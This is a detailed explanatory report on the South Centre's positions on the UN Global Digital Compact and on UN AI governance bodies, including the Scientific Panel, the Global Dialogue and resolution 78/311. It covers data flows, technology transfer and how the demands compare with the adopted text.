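# The South Centre and UN processes on AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

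## What the South Centre is and how the UN came to discuss AI

The South Centre is an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, based in Geneva, with 54 member states. It does policy research and helps developing countries in international negotiations on trade, health, tax, intellectual property, climate and, more recently, digital technology. Since 2023 it has commented on United Nations (UN) efforts to govern digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Those efforts produced the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Two bodies concerned only with AI followed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for the UN. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a meeting of governments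 and other participants, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

### From the South Commission to a treaty organization

In 1986 Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, announced an independent "South Commission" to look for solutions to the South's economic problems from the South's own perspective. Its 28 members, drawn from across the developing world, began work in Geneva in August 1987 (South Centre, *Welcome Brochure*, 2026). Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, was chairman, and Manmohan Singh, later prime minister of India, was secretary general (Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic documents database, *South Center*). In its 1990 report, *The Challenge to the South*, the commission urged southern countries to work together and to create a secretariat of their own. At its last meeting, in Arusha in October 1990, it set up a follow-up office that was meant to last two years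 and that people called "the Chairman's window in Geneva" (Gosovic, *The Making of the South Centre*, 2020).

The United Nations' *Agreement to Establish the South Centre* (1994) made the office permanent. The treaty opened for signature in September 1994 and entered into force on 30 July 1995, though the Centre dates its founding to 31 July. The founding states promised the organization "full intellectual independence" and told it to answer requests for policy advice and technical support, within its means, from collective bodies of the South such as the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77.

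The Group of 77 is the coalition through which developing countries negotiate jointly at the UN, usually together with China. It has long had more members than its 77 founders. The Centre advises the Group and sends it publications, but the treaty gives the Centre no authority to speak for the Group. Their memberships also differ. The treaty's annex named 130 states that could join the Centre, and most have not. The South Centre's *Member Countries* list does not include Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya or Saudi Arabia, for example. Members include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, and some very small states such as Seychelles and Micronesia.

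Texts from before the summer of 2026 give the South Centre's membership as 55. Ecuador's withdrawal took effect on 27 July, as the United Nations' notice *Ecuador* (2026) confirms, leaving 54. The United Nations' register for the agreement lists only 42 parties, still including Ecuador. The Centre's count is higher because it includes more than a dozen states, among them Angola, Cambodia and Ghana, that signed the agreement in 1994 but never ratified it.

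Each member state has a seat on a Council of Representatives, which appoints a Board whose members serve in a personal capacity. The Board appoints the Executive Director, who runs the secretariat. Member states' contributions are voluntary, and the rest of the Centre's funding comes from Swiss operational support and project money from UN agencies, foundations and development banks. The Executive Director acknowledged "financial challenges" in the South Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the organization was appealing for funds in its *Newsroom* in November 2026. The South Centre's *Secretariat* page lists only eight people working on policy and seven in administration. The staff who write about AI also cover subjects such as investment treaties and trade negotiations.

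The South Centre supports negotiators with briefings, background notes and draft wording that delegations can propose as their own. In 2025 its staff briefed Group of 77 delegates in Geneva and New York on the draft outcome of the UN conference on development finance in Seville, and helped them draft language for it. That year the Centre also briefed the African Group of states, together with the African Union, on digital matters, and in October a UN working group on data governance gave it observer status.

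It is hard to establish how much difference the South Centre's advice makes. The Centre reports that Group of 77 negotiators "actively used" its position that AI governance needs a framework anchored in the UN. This is the Centre's assessment of its own work, and the passage identifies no negotiation or adopted sentence that an outsider could use to check it. Many developing countries already preferred UN forums, so a shared position is weak evidence that the Centre's advice produced it.

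### How to read its publications

The Centre publishes under two kinds of authority. Submissions, comments and statements go out in its own name. Papers by individual authors carry a notice that the views are theirs and "do not represent the institutional views of the South Centre or its Member States". The South Centre's *Research Paper Publication Guidelines* (2022), South Centre's *Policy Brief Publication Guidelines* (2022) and South Centre's *SouthViews Publication Guidelines* (2023) set out the formats:

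| Type | Whose view | Usual length | Checks before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, comment or submission | The South Centre | Varies | Outside these guidelines |
| Research paper | The authors | 17,000 to 21,000 words | Internal or external review, then the Executive Director |
| Policy brief | The authors | Up to 10 pages | Internal or external review, then the Executive Director |
| SouthViews article | The authors | Up to 3,000 words | Editing and proofreading |

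Most of the detailed argument about AI is in papers signed by individual authors. The South Centre has issued few institutional texts on the subject. The main ones are comments on a draft of the Compact in August 2024, a statement on the wider Pact for the Future that October, and a statement to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Anyone looking for the South Centre's view on, say, industrial policy for AI will therefore usually end up quoting an individual author.

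The disclaimer should be taken literally, but the Centre is still involved in the papers. Its staff write most of them, the Executive Director sees the longer ones, and the Centre sends formal notice of them to the Geneva missions of the Group of 77 and China. *The Global Digital Compact* (Correa, Danish and colleagues, 2023), the Centre's fullest early study of the Compact, carries the same disclaimer even though the Executive Director is its first named author. A signed paper is decent evidence of how the secretariat thinks, but poor evidence of what the 54 member governments would accept. The same is true of an institutional statement, since nothing in the founding treaty commits member states to what the Centre says.

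Five names come up repeatedly. Carlos Correa, an Argentine lawyer and economist known mainly for his work on intellectual property, has been Executive Director since July 2018. The Board is now looking for his successor and will accept applications until 31 December 2026. Daniel Uribe, a lawyer from Ecuador, is Lead Programme Officer in the sustainable development and climate change programme. Danish, an Indian lawyer who uses a single name, is a Programme Officer in the same programme. Vahini Naidu coordinates the trade programme and used to negotiate on trade and e-commerce for South Africa. Aishwarya Narayanan wrote a 2025 brief on the Compact and co-wrote a 2026 brief on AI summits with Danish. She is not on the Centre's staff list, so she is probably an outside author.

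### From digital cooperation to AI

AI came onto the UN's agenda as one of many topics in digital governance. In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, which reported in 2019. He responded with a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* in June 2020. In 2021 he proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a broad report on the future of international cooperation. According to Correa and colleagues, he wanted the compact to cover connecting people who lack internet access, keeping the internet from splitting apart, giving people choices about their data, applying human rights online, ensuring accountability for discrimination and misleading content, and aligning AI with shared global values.

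Guterres detailed the proposal in May 2023 in *A Global Digital Compact*, the fifth in a series of policy briefs following up *Our Common Agenda* (Policy Brief 5). ChatGPT had been released six months earlier, and the UN soon began a separate process on AI. In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. That month, at the Summit of the Future in New York, member states adopted the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact included plans for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025.

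One reason for a compact was that digital governance was fragmented across many forums with overlapping agendas and different memberships. No single UN body deals with digital questions. Correa and colleagues point to a subset of World Trade Organization members negotiating on e-commerce and cross-border data, the World Health Organization overseeing digital health, and the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies working on AI ethics. They worry that a small delegation cannot follow every forum and that absent states have little say in the rules. But they write that fragmentation is not necessarily a problem in itself, and that merging everything is not necessarily a cure. On that reasoning, a new UN process helps only if it replaces or coordinates some of the existing forums, and one that just adds meetings makes things worse for the countries it is supposed to serve.

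### What a General Assembly text can oblige states to do

The General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote, adopted the Compact and the resolution that set up the two AI bodies. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow the Assembly to discuss issues and make recommendations, but not to legislate for states, and it has no direct authority over companies. A government can therefore ignore the Compact without breaking a treaty.

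The General Assembly has real power within the UN. It approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay (Article 17), and it can create subsidiary bodies (Article 22). So it can establish a panel of scientists and tell the UN's staff to support it, but it cannot make any country fund computing centres abroad or any company open its models to inspection.

Assembly texts can also contribute to international law indirectly. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that resolutions can sometimes provide evidence of an emerging rule of customary law, depending on their content and how states adopted them. A customary rule also requires consistent practice by states, and they have had little time to develop any since adopting the compact two years ago.

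Nobody can enforce the Compact, but it carries political weight. Kishore Singh, in a 2025 brief listed on the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* page, describes it as a series of decisions with "political commitments for action". Delegates can cite agreed wording in the next negotiation, and a government asking for money can point to a promise that donors accepted. This is why the Centre takes care over the wording. But the lack of enforcement limits what good drafting can achieve, because a government can claim to have kept a promise of finance that has no amount, payer or date.

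### The digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people and countries that can use digital technology and those that cannot. Its simplest measure is internet access. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, down from its 2022 estimate of 2.7 billion, which Correa and colleagues used. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, cites ITU figures showing that 94 percent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries.

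Danish treats a usable connection as a precondition for benefiting from AI. He cites an ITU estimate that closing the connectivity gap by 2030 would cost $2.6 to 2.8 trillion, covering networks, affordable devices, skills and regulation. By comparison, he puts global investment in AI at more than $1.5 trillion, concentrated in a handful of large economies. But a country can bring its whole population online and still lack computing power, trained engineers or any say over how foreign firms use its data. Danish fears that such countries will supply data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere, even as the number of people offline falls.

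### Multilateral or multistakeholder

States disagree about who should settle these matters. In multilateral governance states decide, while in multistakeholder governance companies, civil society and technical experts join them in the discussion and sometimes in the decision. This disagreement predates the current interest in AI and took its lasting form at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

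The sharpest dispute there was over the internet's system of names and addresses, which ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed under contract to the US government. Several developing countries wanted an intergovernmental body to take over its supervision, but the United States refused. The compromise reached in Tunis was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies, civil society and engineers. The forum can discuss almost anything but cannot make decisions. Governments also agreed to pursue "enhanced cooperation" among themselves on public policy for the internet, but disagreed for years about what the phrase meant.

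According to Correa and colleagues, developed countries have historically argued that a body made up only of states would allow censorship and destroy the idea of a free internet, while most developing countries think the multistakeholder model magnifies corporate lobbying at the public's expense. Correa and colleagues add that concern about platforms' market power, misinformation and hate speech has persuaded most countries that some regulation is necessary.

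Both complaints have substance. Some of the states that would vote in an intergovernmental body do censor the internet heavily, and several of them, including China and Iran, are members of the South Centre. Open meetings, meanwhile, favour those with the money to attend, and a large technology company can send more specialists than many governments can. State-only talks would not solve this second problem, because a vote is less useful to a delegation that has had no time to study the text. Correa and colleagues themselves observe that developing countries struggle in trade and investment negotiations, where states already make the decisions, because they lack staff and bargaining power.

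Perhaps for this reason, the Centre's papers do not support a purely intergovernmental model. Danish wants developing countries to lead in multilateral forums but also calls for collaboration among many stakeholders "at all levels", citing the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 as one opportunity. UN member states have also kept both models. In their twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society in December 2025, they made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, though still without the power to make binding decisions.

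## What the South Centre asked of the Global Digital Compact and what it got

Before governments adopted the Compact, the South Centre made a submission in April 2023, published a research paper in December 2023 and commented on a late draft in August 2024. The research paper, by Correa and colleagues, is much longer and more ambitious than the other two texts, which the Centre issued in its own name. It contains most of the detailed demands, including nearly all of those on AI.

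### The April 2023 submission

Consultations on the Compact began in January 2023 under the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda, who held sessions on eight themes. The South Centre wrote on one of them, human rights online. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) argues mainly that digital rights depend on material conditions. Someone without electricity, a device, a connection or basic digital skills gets little from a right to free expression online. The Centre therefore wanted governments to treat access to these as part of human rights, and to define new rights where existing law has gaps. Its examples include rights to connectivity and "digital self-determination", and a right not to be profiled.

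It also recommended that digital service providers not use personal data for financial gain. Read literally, this would end advertising-funded search, email and social media, which are free to users who might struggle to pay for them. The Centre did not propose another way to fund these services.

Other recommendations dealt with problems that going digital can cause. The Centre warned that investment in digital projects could push poor countries further into debt. It called for affordable renewable energy, durable, repairable devices, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. AI comes up only once, as a technology that might affect employment in services.

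### The December 2023 paper

By December 2023, Guterres had made a concrete proposal in his Policy Brief 5. Correa and colleagues reviewed it point by point. They thought he had described many of the problems correctly but proposed little that would fix them.

Market power is the clearest example. Guterres warned that developing countries could become "mere providers of raw data" and then have to pay for services built on it, but he offered no remedy. Correa and colleagues suggest competition rules that give smaller firms room to grow, and principles for taxing companies that do business in a country without a physical presence there. Governments can adopt such measures on their own, but a small country has little leverage over a company like Google, so an agreed UN principle might have helped.

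Guterres wanted an "open, free, secure and human-centred" digital future. Correa and colleagues wanted development added, either to that phrase or as a separate principle, and did not accept "innovation" as a substitute. They also wanted specific targets but did not suggest any figures. They argued that without targets, nobody could measure progress and new UN bodies might do more harm than good.

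Policy Brief 5 also left out technology transfer, which means passing on technology together with the knowledge needed to use and adapt it. Article 66.2 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property already requires developed countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but Correa and colleagues say that developed countries underapply or ignore it. They also object that Policy Brief 5 mentioned intellectual property only to say that data standards should fully respect it, when today's rich countries caught up technologically under looser rules and strict rules now stop others from doing the same. This is a reasonable argument about industrial history, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI, because a country that could copy a model's design freely would still need chips, electricity and engineers to run it.

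On finance, Guterres proposed reserving a percentage of international development assistance for digital transformation. Correa and colleagues reply that aid to developing countries had fallen, partly because donors were spending a growing share at home on hosting refugees. They argue that reserving a share without adding new money would therefore take funds from education, health, housing and food. That follows if the total is fixed, but some digital projects serve schools and clinics, so the trade-off is not always as stark as they suggest.

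### What the paper asked for on AI

Correa and colleagues made these demands on AI:

- Go beyond ethics and deal with algorithmic bias, redress and injustice.
- Add to industry self-regulation, with some initiatives run as alternatives to industry's own, and put responsibility on companies as well as states.
- Leave states enough room to regulate how companies develop AI, as well as how people use it.
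- Consider requiring an impact assessment or regulatory approval before any new technology goes on the market.
- Explore alternatives to the European Union's risk-based AI Act, such as the human rights assessments in a draft Brazilian law.
- Consider whether and how to set a legally binding international standard that reflects developing countries' interests, and which multilateral forum should adopt it.
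- Consider ways to share the revenue that AI generates from public data, while keeping enough training data available for AI development.

Approval before release is the most demanding of these. It would apply to "all new technologies", which covers a weather app as well as a large language model. It also requires a regulator with staff who can test a system, and many developing countries have few such people. They would probably rely on decisions made in Brussels, Washington or Beijing. Large firms can also afford compliance costs more easily, and the paper itself raises the concern that new rules might entrench today's market leaders.

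The argument for a binding standard is that companies and governments can ignore a voluntary one. Correa and colleagues are unsure whether even UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all its member states adopted, has much effect on national strategies. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and one without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading AI developers.

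The revenue proposal, which reappeared in 2026 as a call to treat training data as a sovereign resource, includes no mechanism for carrying it out. Someone would have to decide which data counts as public, how much one dataset contributed to a model trained on thousands, and whether the money should go to a government or to the people whose data it is. A charge on training data would also fall on developers in the Global South, who have less money to pay it.

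### Data that crosses borders

Data localization is a legal requirement to store data in the country where it was collected. Correa and colleagues wanted the Compact to allow for it, which they describe as a sovereign right that states can use in the public interest. Their main examples are medical and financial data. They argue that companies in a handful of countries have the infrastructure and skills to turn data into products. If data flows freely, those companies collect it from everywhere and developing countries buy back the results. Restricting the flow would give a country some control over its data and perhaps a chance to build its own industry.

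The technology industry wants data to move freely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) welcomed the "affirmative support" for cross-border flows in the July 2024 draft of the Compact. The UN's own trade and development body, UNCTAD, takes a similar position, which makes the industry's view harder to discount as self-interest. According to Correa and colleagues, UNCTAD's 2021 report on the digital economy favoured free flow as far as possible, with safeguards for legitimate national objectives. A small exporter in Kenya may depend on foreign cloud storage and payment services, and a localization rule could raise its costs or cut off its access. Local storage also makes it easier for the local government to access data, which is a risk where privacy law is weak.

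AI makes the choice harder. Correa and colleagues concede that limiting access to databases can hold back research and development, and that AI development needs access to training data. If five countries share a language and each keeps its data at home, none may have enough to train a good model in that language. A country can store data locally and still share it, but Correa and colleagues do not explain how it should do both.

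The right to regulate data flows is therefore easier to defend than a broad localization rule. In October 2023, even the United States, long the main advocate of free flows, withdrew its support for provisions promoting them in e-commerce talks among World Trade Organization members. The South Centre's institutional position is also milder than the paper's. The Centre's *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024) asked that countries keep their ability to regulate cross-border flows and did not mention localization.

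### Who should write the rules

Both 2023 texts called for negotiations led by states, with rules on conflicts of interest. The concern was that large technology companies would use the UN to promote their business interests and gain legitimacy. In its submission, the South Centre proposed a policy that would let participants challenge anyone with a conflict of interest in decision-making, modelled on the World Health Organization's guidelines for protecting health policy from the tobacco industry.

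Tobacco is an awkward comparison because health officials can do their work without cigarette makers, while a government that wants to connect its villages usually needs telecoms and technology companies. Correa and colleagues partly accept this, since they want companies to invest in underserved areas. They also cite a better precedent, the World Health Organization's general framework for dealing with outside groups, although they call it limited. Such rules can let companies give evidence while keeping them out of decisions.

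Many civil society groups were more worried about governments. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published for a wider group of signatories, raised human rights concerns about the July draft. The signatories also complained that the UN had not made this draft public, though it had published all the earlier ones. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) listed similar concerns about the future of multistakeholder internet governance. In this case, a state-led process had excluded the communities that the South Centre wanted to include.

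But civil society was divided. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* urged governments to reject multistakeholder governance on an "equal footing", a position close to the South Centre's. In an article published by the Centre, *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2024) also criticized an early draft for doing too little about data monopolies and democratic participation.

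Internet shutdowns are the hardest case for a state-led process. Policy Brief 5 asked states to avoid blanket shutdowns and to keep targeted measures proportionate. Correa and colleagues reply that authoritarian governments use shutdowns to silence critics, so letting those governments judge what is proportionate is "unhelpful". They propose a right to internet access, grounded in human rights treaties, and a universal declaration on digital rights. They do not say who would judge a government that broke the rule. Many activists did not want states alone to write the Compact, and the use of shutdowns against critics shows why.

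### The August 2024 comments

The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the third revision of the text, went to governments on 11 July under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected before the 16 July deadline. Governments objected, more than ten of them according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, and negotiations continued.

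The South Centre sent its comments in late August, about a month before the summit. It supported the draft overall and asked for follow-up through a multilateral body with lasting funding and adequate representation of developing countries. It also made specific requests about two paragraphs.

One of the South Centre's requests was to delete the reference to intellectual property in paragraph 38(c) of the draft Compact. That paragraph committed governments to give people more control over how others use their data, including through legal protections for "data privacy and intellectual property". The South Centre argued that a knowledge society needs fair access to information, and it wanted the Compact to encourage copyright exceptions for research, preservation and teaching across borders. The adopted Compact keeps the reference, in what is now paragraph 39(c), and does not call for copyright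 exceptions.

Deleting the reference may not have served the Centre's wider aims. Copyright is one of the few legal tools that a writer or musician in the Global South can use to demand payment from a company that trains AI on their work, though it can also keep students from textbooks, as Correa and colleagues point out. Keeping the reference and calling for exceptions for research and education would have met the Centre's main concern while doing less to weaken creators' claims.

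The other request was about paragraph 45, on cross-border data flows. The Centre wanted it to focus on sharing practices and understanding different legal frameworks, and to protect countries' ability to regulate. The paragraph is almost unchanged in the final text, as paragraph 46. It still calls data flows "a critical driver of the digital economy" and has governments look for ways to let data "flow with trust". The next paragraph commits governments to consultations that compare their regulatory approaches and gather best practices. That commitment was already in the July draft, before the Centre commented, although it resembles what the Centre asked for.

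### The demands and the adopted text

The General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). Russia had tried that day to amend the Pact with a paragraph against UN intervention in domestic affairs. Iran, a South Centre member, co-sponsored the amendment, which failed.

| Demand | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development as a guiding principle | 8(b): the Compact is "development-oriented" and rooted in the UN's 2030 development goals | Met |
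| Measurable targets | 11(b): finance to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people, by 2030; most other commitments have a date but no figure | Partly met |
| Remedies for market power | 8(f): inclusion requires tackling concentrated market power; no competition or tax measures | Partly met |
| Technology transfer | 8(l) and 21: transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Partly met |
| Freedom to regulate data flows and require local storage | 46: data flows that respect "applicable legal frameworks"; nothing on local storage | Partly met |
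| A binding AI standard and approval before release | 56: a scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither with regulatory powers | Absent |

"Partly met" overstates some of the results. Under "mutually agreed terms", the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it, so the phrase adds nothing to what companies must already do. The sentence on market power states the problem, much as Policy Brief 5 did, but proposes no remedy. Late in the talks, governments also weakened the target for financing development data, from a 50 percent increase in the July draft to an increase without a figure in the adopted text.

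The conflict-of-interest policy is absent too. On shutdowns, the July draft would have allowed restrictions on internet access that passed tests such as necessity and proportionality. The adopted paragraph, 29(d), commits governments to refrain from shutdowns and from measures targeting internet access. It drops the tests, which Correa and colleagues did not trust governments to apply, but there is still no one to enforce the commitment.

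Here too, a match between the South Centre's requests and the Compact's text does not show that the Centre had influence. The wording on development, market power and technology transfer was already in the July draft, so it did not come from the August comments. The 2023 texts came early enough to have influenced the Compact, but the phrase about agreed terms closely resembles one of the UN's 2015 development targets and may have come from there. Better evidence would be a delegation's proposal that used the Centre's language and then appeared in the next draft.

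### The working group on data governance

Governments postponed the harder questions about data. In paragraph 48 they asked a UN body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, to set up a working group on data governance. The group could make recommendations on common principles, compatible data systems, cross-border flows and "sharing the benefits of data". Sharing these benefits is the closest the Compact comes to the paper's idea of sharing AI revenue.

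The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data called this mandate a significant achievement because it named a responsible body and a deadline, while the rest of the Compact has few specifics. CCIA, an industry lobby, also welcomed it, describing the paragraph as a dialogue on "facilitating trusted cross-border data flows". Support from both CCIA and advocates of benefit-sharing suggests that the mandate had settled little.

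The group has 27 state members and 27 non-state members, eight of them from business, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. This is far from the state-led model the South Centre wanted, and the Centre is only an observer. Brazil leads the work on benefit-sharing with a business representative from APCO, a consultancy. CCIA had endorsed APCO's comments on the Compact. A conflict-of-interest policy like the one the Centre proposed would at least have given others a way to question this choice of co-lead.

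At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States opposed mentioning the UN's development goals in the group's terms of reference. It also argued that data governance is a national matter, and that the group should share information and build capacity instead of drafting universal principles. The South Centre's August 2024 comments also favoured sharing practices and leaving countries free to regulate, though the Centre wants that freedom partly so that developing countries can regulate American companies.

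Members settled the dispute over the terms of reference in July 2025 by simply referring to paragraph 48. If they cannot agree on an issue, the chair will describe the disagreement in a note. The group was due to report by the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. UNCTAD lists a seventh meeting on 8 and 9 September to prepare that report. The group's recommendations will not be binding, but trade agreements can be, and contributors to the group's work noted that modern trade agreements often limit data localization. A government that wants to keep the option of local storage therefore has more at stake in its trade negotiations than in this group.

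### Verdicts in 2025

In February 2025, Viviana Munoz Tellez and four colleagues at the South Centre gave the whole Pact for the Future a lukewarm review in a research paper listed on the Centre's Compact page. They welcomed the Pact as a sign that governments could still agree on something while great powers were retreating into unilateralism. But they found it short on commitments that would change global governance or solve the most pressing problems.

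Outside the Centre, Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation* (2024) made a similar assessment. Alison Gillwald, the organisation's director, saw a "significant erosion" of equity, redress and commitments to solidarity funding beyond AI, but thought it was perhaps a triumph that governments had agreed on anything. Narayanan was more positive in an April 2025 South Centre brief. She considered the Compact the first truly multilateral instrument to cover digital governance comprehensively, though she noted considerable confusion about how it fits with existing UN processes.

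Uribe made the most specific criticism in a March 2025 policy brief for the South Centre, *Will the Global Digital Compact ensure an equitable future for Developing Countries?* He objects that the Compact does not treat access to electricity as a condition of digital inclusion, although the Centre had urged this in 2023. Nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity at the end of 2022. The Compact's connectivity commitments cover satellites, schools, hospitals and the price of broadband, but these don't help a household that cannot charge a phone. Governments promised to connect everyone to the internet, and they cannot keep that promise without electricity, even if the UN deals with energy elsewhere.

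Uribe also finds that the Compact lacks enforcement mechanisms and relies on existing human rights law without addressing whether the digital world needs new rights. He proposes using the binding treaty on business and human rights that states have been negotiating at the Human Rights Council. He wants it to cover digital operations explicitly, require companies to check for risks to digital rights, and give people a remedy for data breaches and algorithmic discrimination. The treaty would have the legal force that the Compact lacks, at least in countries that ratified it. But the Council opened that process in 2014, and by Uribe's account the negotiators had not yet discussed digital technology.

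## The Advisory Body's report and the design of the new UN bodies, 2023 to 2025

While governments negotiated the Compact, the Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, worked on separate proposals for AI. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members served in a personal capacity and called their final report a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with all of it. They published it on 19 September 2024, three days before the General Assembly adopted the Compact.

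### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined which of the 193 UN member states were party to seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Its best-known finding is that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none.

The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and of the G20 (both 2019)
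- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024).

The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

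The figure of seven follows from the choice of sample. Only G7 members are party to a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have been party to every initiative in the sample. The figure of 118 would stay the same without the G7 statement, but it depends on leaving out the UN. The General Assembly adopted both of its resolutions by consensus, so counting either one would have reduced the 118 to zero. The exclusion makes sense if the question is who takes part in AI governance outside the UN, but it is easy to miss in the UN press release that IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes, which refers only to "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives".

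The 118 countries include 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

Still, the count measures signatures, so a country that signed the Bletchley Declaration scores the same as the United Kingdom, which hosted the summit, and Tuvalu counts as much as India. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, all South Centre members, are each party to at least one of the seven initiatives, and more than half the world's people live in the 75 countries that joined at least one. The South Centre's largest members therefore already have access to some of these forums, while many of its smallest have access to none.

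### What became of the recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It also discussed an international AI agency but did not propose creating one.

| Recommendation | In the Compact | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Agreed | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Agreed | An annual meeting of up to two days |
| AI standards exchange | A call for interoperable standards, without an exchange | Compatibility of governance approaches became a theme of the Global Dialogue |
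| Capacity development network | Commitments to capacity-building and partnerships | Guterres called for a global network, and member states responded |
| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | A proposal for $1 to 3 billion in 2025, then a call for $3 billion in 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | A working group on data governance, the nearest equivalent | Talks on non-binding recommendations |
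| AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office to coordinate digital work across the UN | An existing office took on the role in January 2025 |

The link between the Advisory Body's final report and the Compact is clearest for the fund, because governments explicitly asked Guterres to take the body's recommendation into account. Governments had been negotiating the panel and the dialogue for months before the report appeared, so those two commitments cannot have originated there, although the interim report of December 2023 may have contributed to them.

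The Advisory Body's standards exchange would have kept a public register of definitions and standards. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by June 2024, up from three in 2018, and found no agreed definitions of terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. A small regulator would probably benefit more from such a register than from another conference.

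### What the South Centre said about the report

The South Centre lists no dedicated response to the Advisory Body's report among its papers on the Compact. The fullest discussion is in its Policy Brief 140, published in April 2025, where Narayanan gives only her own views. She summarizes the report's warning that a few developers could end up governing a technology that affects people who have no say in it. She lists the seven recommendations without saying which ones developing countries should push for. She also omits the count of 118, which would have supported her point that most existing initiatives are far from global.

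Her account of the negotiations is more informative. The old split between multilateral and multistakeholder governance became a dispute over institutions. Developed countries objected that new UN bodies, including those the Advisory Body had proposed, would duplicate existing work. They objected most strongly to the new office, partly because its work might overlap with that of the ITU. In the end the UN converted the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025. It covers digital technology in general, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted a small office for AI.

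Narayanan also noticed that within months of adopting the Compact, some governments were uncomfortable repeating its language in other UN resolutions. She took this as a reason to doubt how widely governments accepted the Compact.

### Resolution 78/311 and Correa's reading of it

The General Assembly had taken up AI capacity-building before the Compact. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States led that effort. China then proposed resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). It had 28 sponsors when the draft went to the Assembly in June and more than 140 when the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July, according to *UN General Assembly unanimously adopts resolution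 to bridge global AI divide* (Capital Ethiopia, 2024).

In the resolution, governments resolve to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. They encourage one another to train people, share knowledge, set up voluntary joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", the phrase that also weakens the Compact. They do not name any sum of money. Their most concrete request is for the Secretary-General to use existing resources to report on the challenges that developing countries face. The resolution does not cover military AI.

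Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China has an interest in this principle because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. Other developing countries might benefit from it too, but it does not oblige the United States to change its policy.

In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, Correa (2024) highlights this paragraph and the resolution's support for open-source software and open models. He argues that open models can be essential for developing countries. A university in Dakar, for example, can adapt an open model without paying a foreign company for every query, provided it has computers to run the model.

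Elsewhere Correa wrongly writes that the resolution calls for international agreements on AI governance and for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks. The text does not mention cyberattacks, and the only frameworks it calls for are voluntary ones for cooperation on capacity-building. His description of it as "a comprehensive framework for responsible AI governance" is therefore hard to defend. He is more cautious about implementation, which he expects to be hindered by divergent national interests, unequal resources and the speed of technological change.

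### Cooperation without obligations

In SouthViews 285, a March 2025 South Centre article on cooperation under the Compact, Danish repeated Correa's description of resolution 78/311. He reads the Compact itself more carefully, pointing out that it does not oblige developed countries to transfer technology or build capacity. He calls its paragraph on pooling training resources and funds "only a call without material commitments". He expects the Compact to remain underfunded unless governments make binding financial commitments and companies and philanthropies also pledge money.

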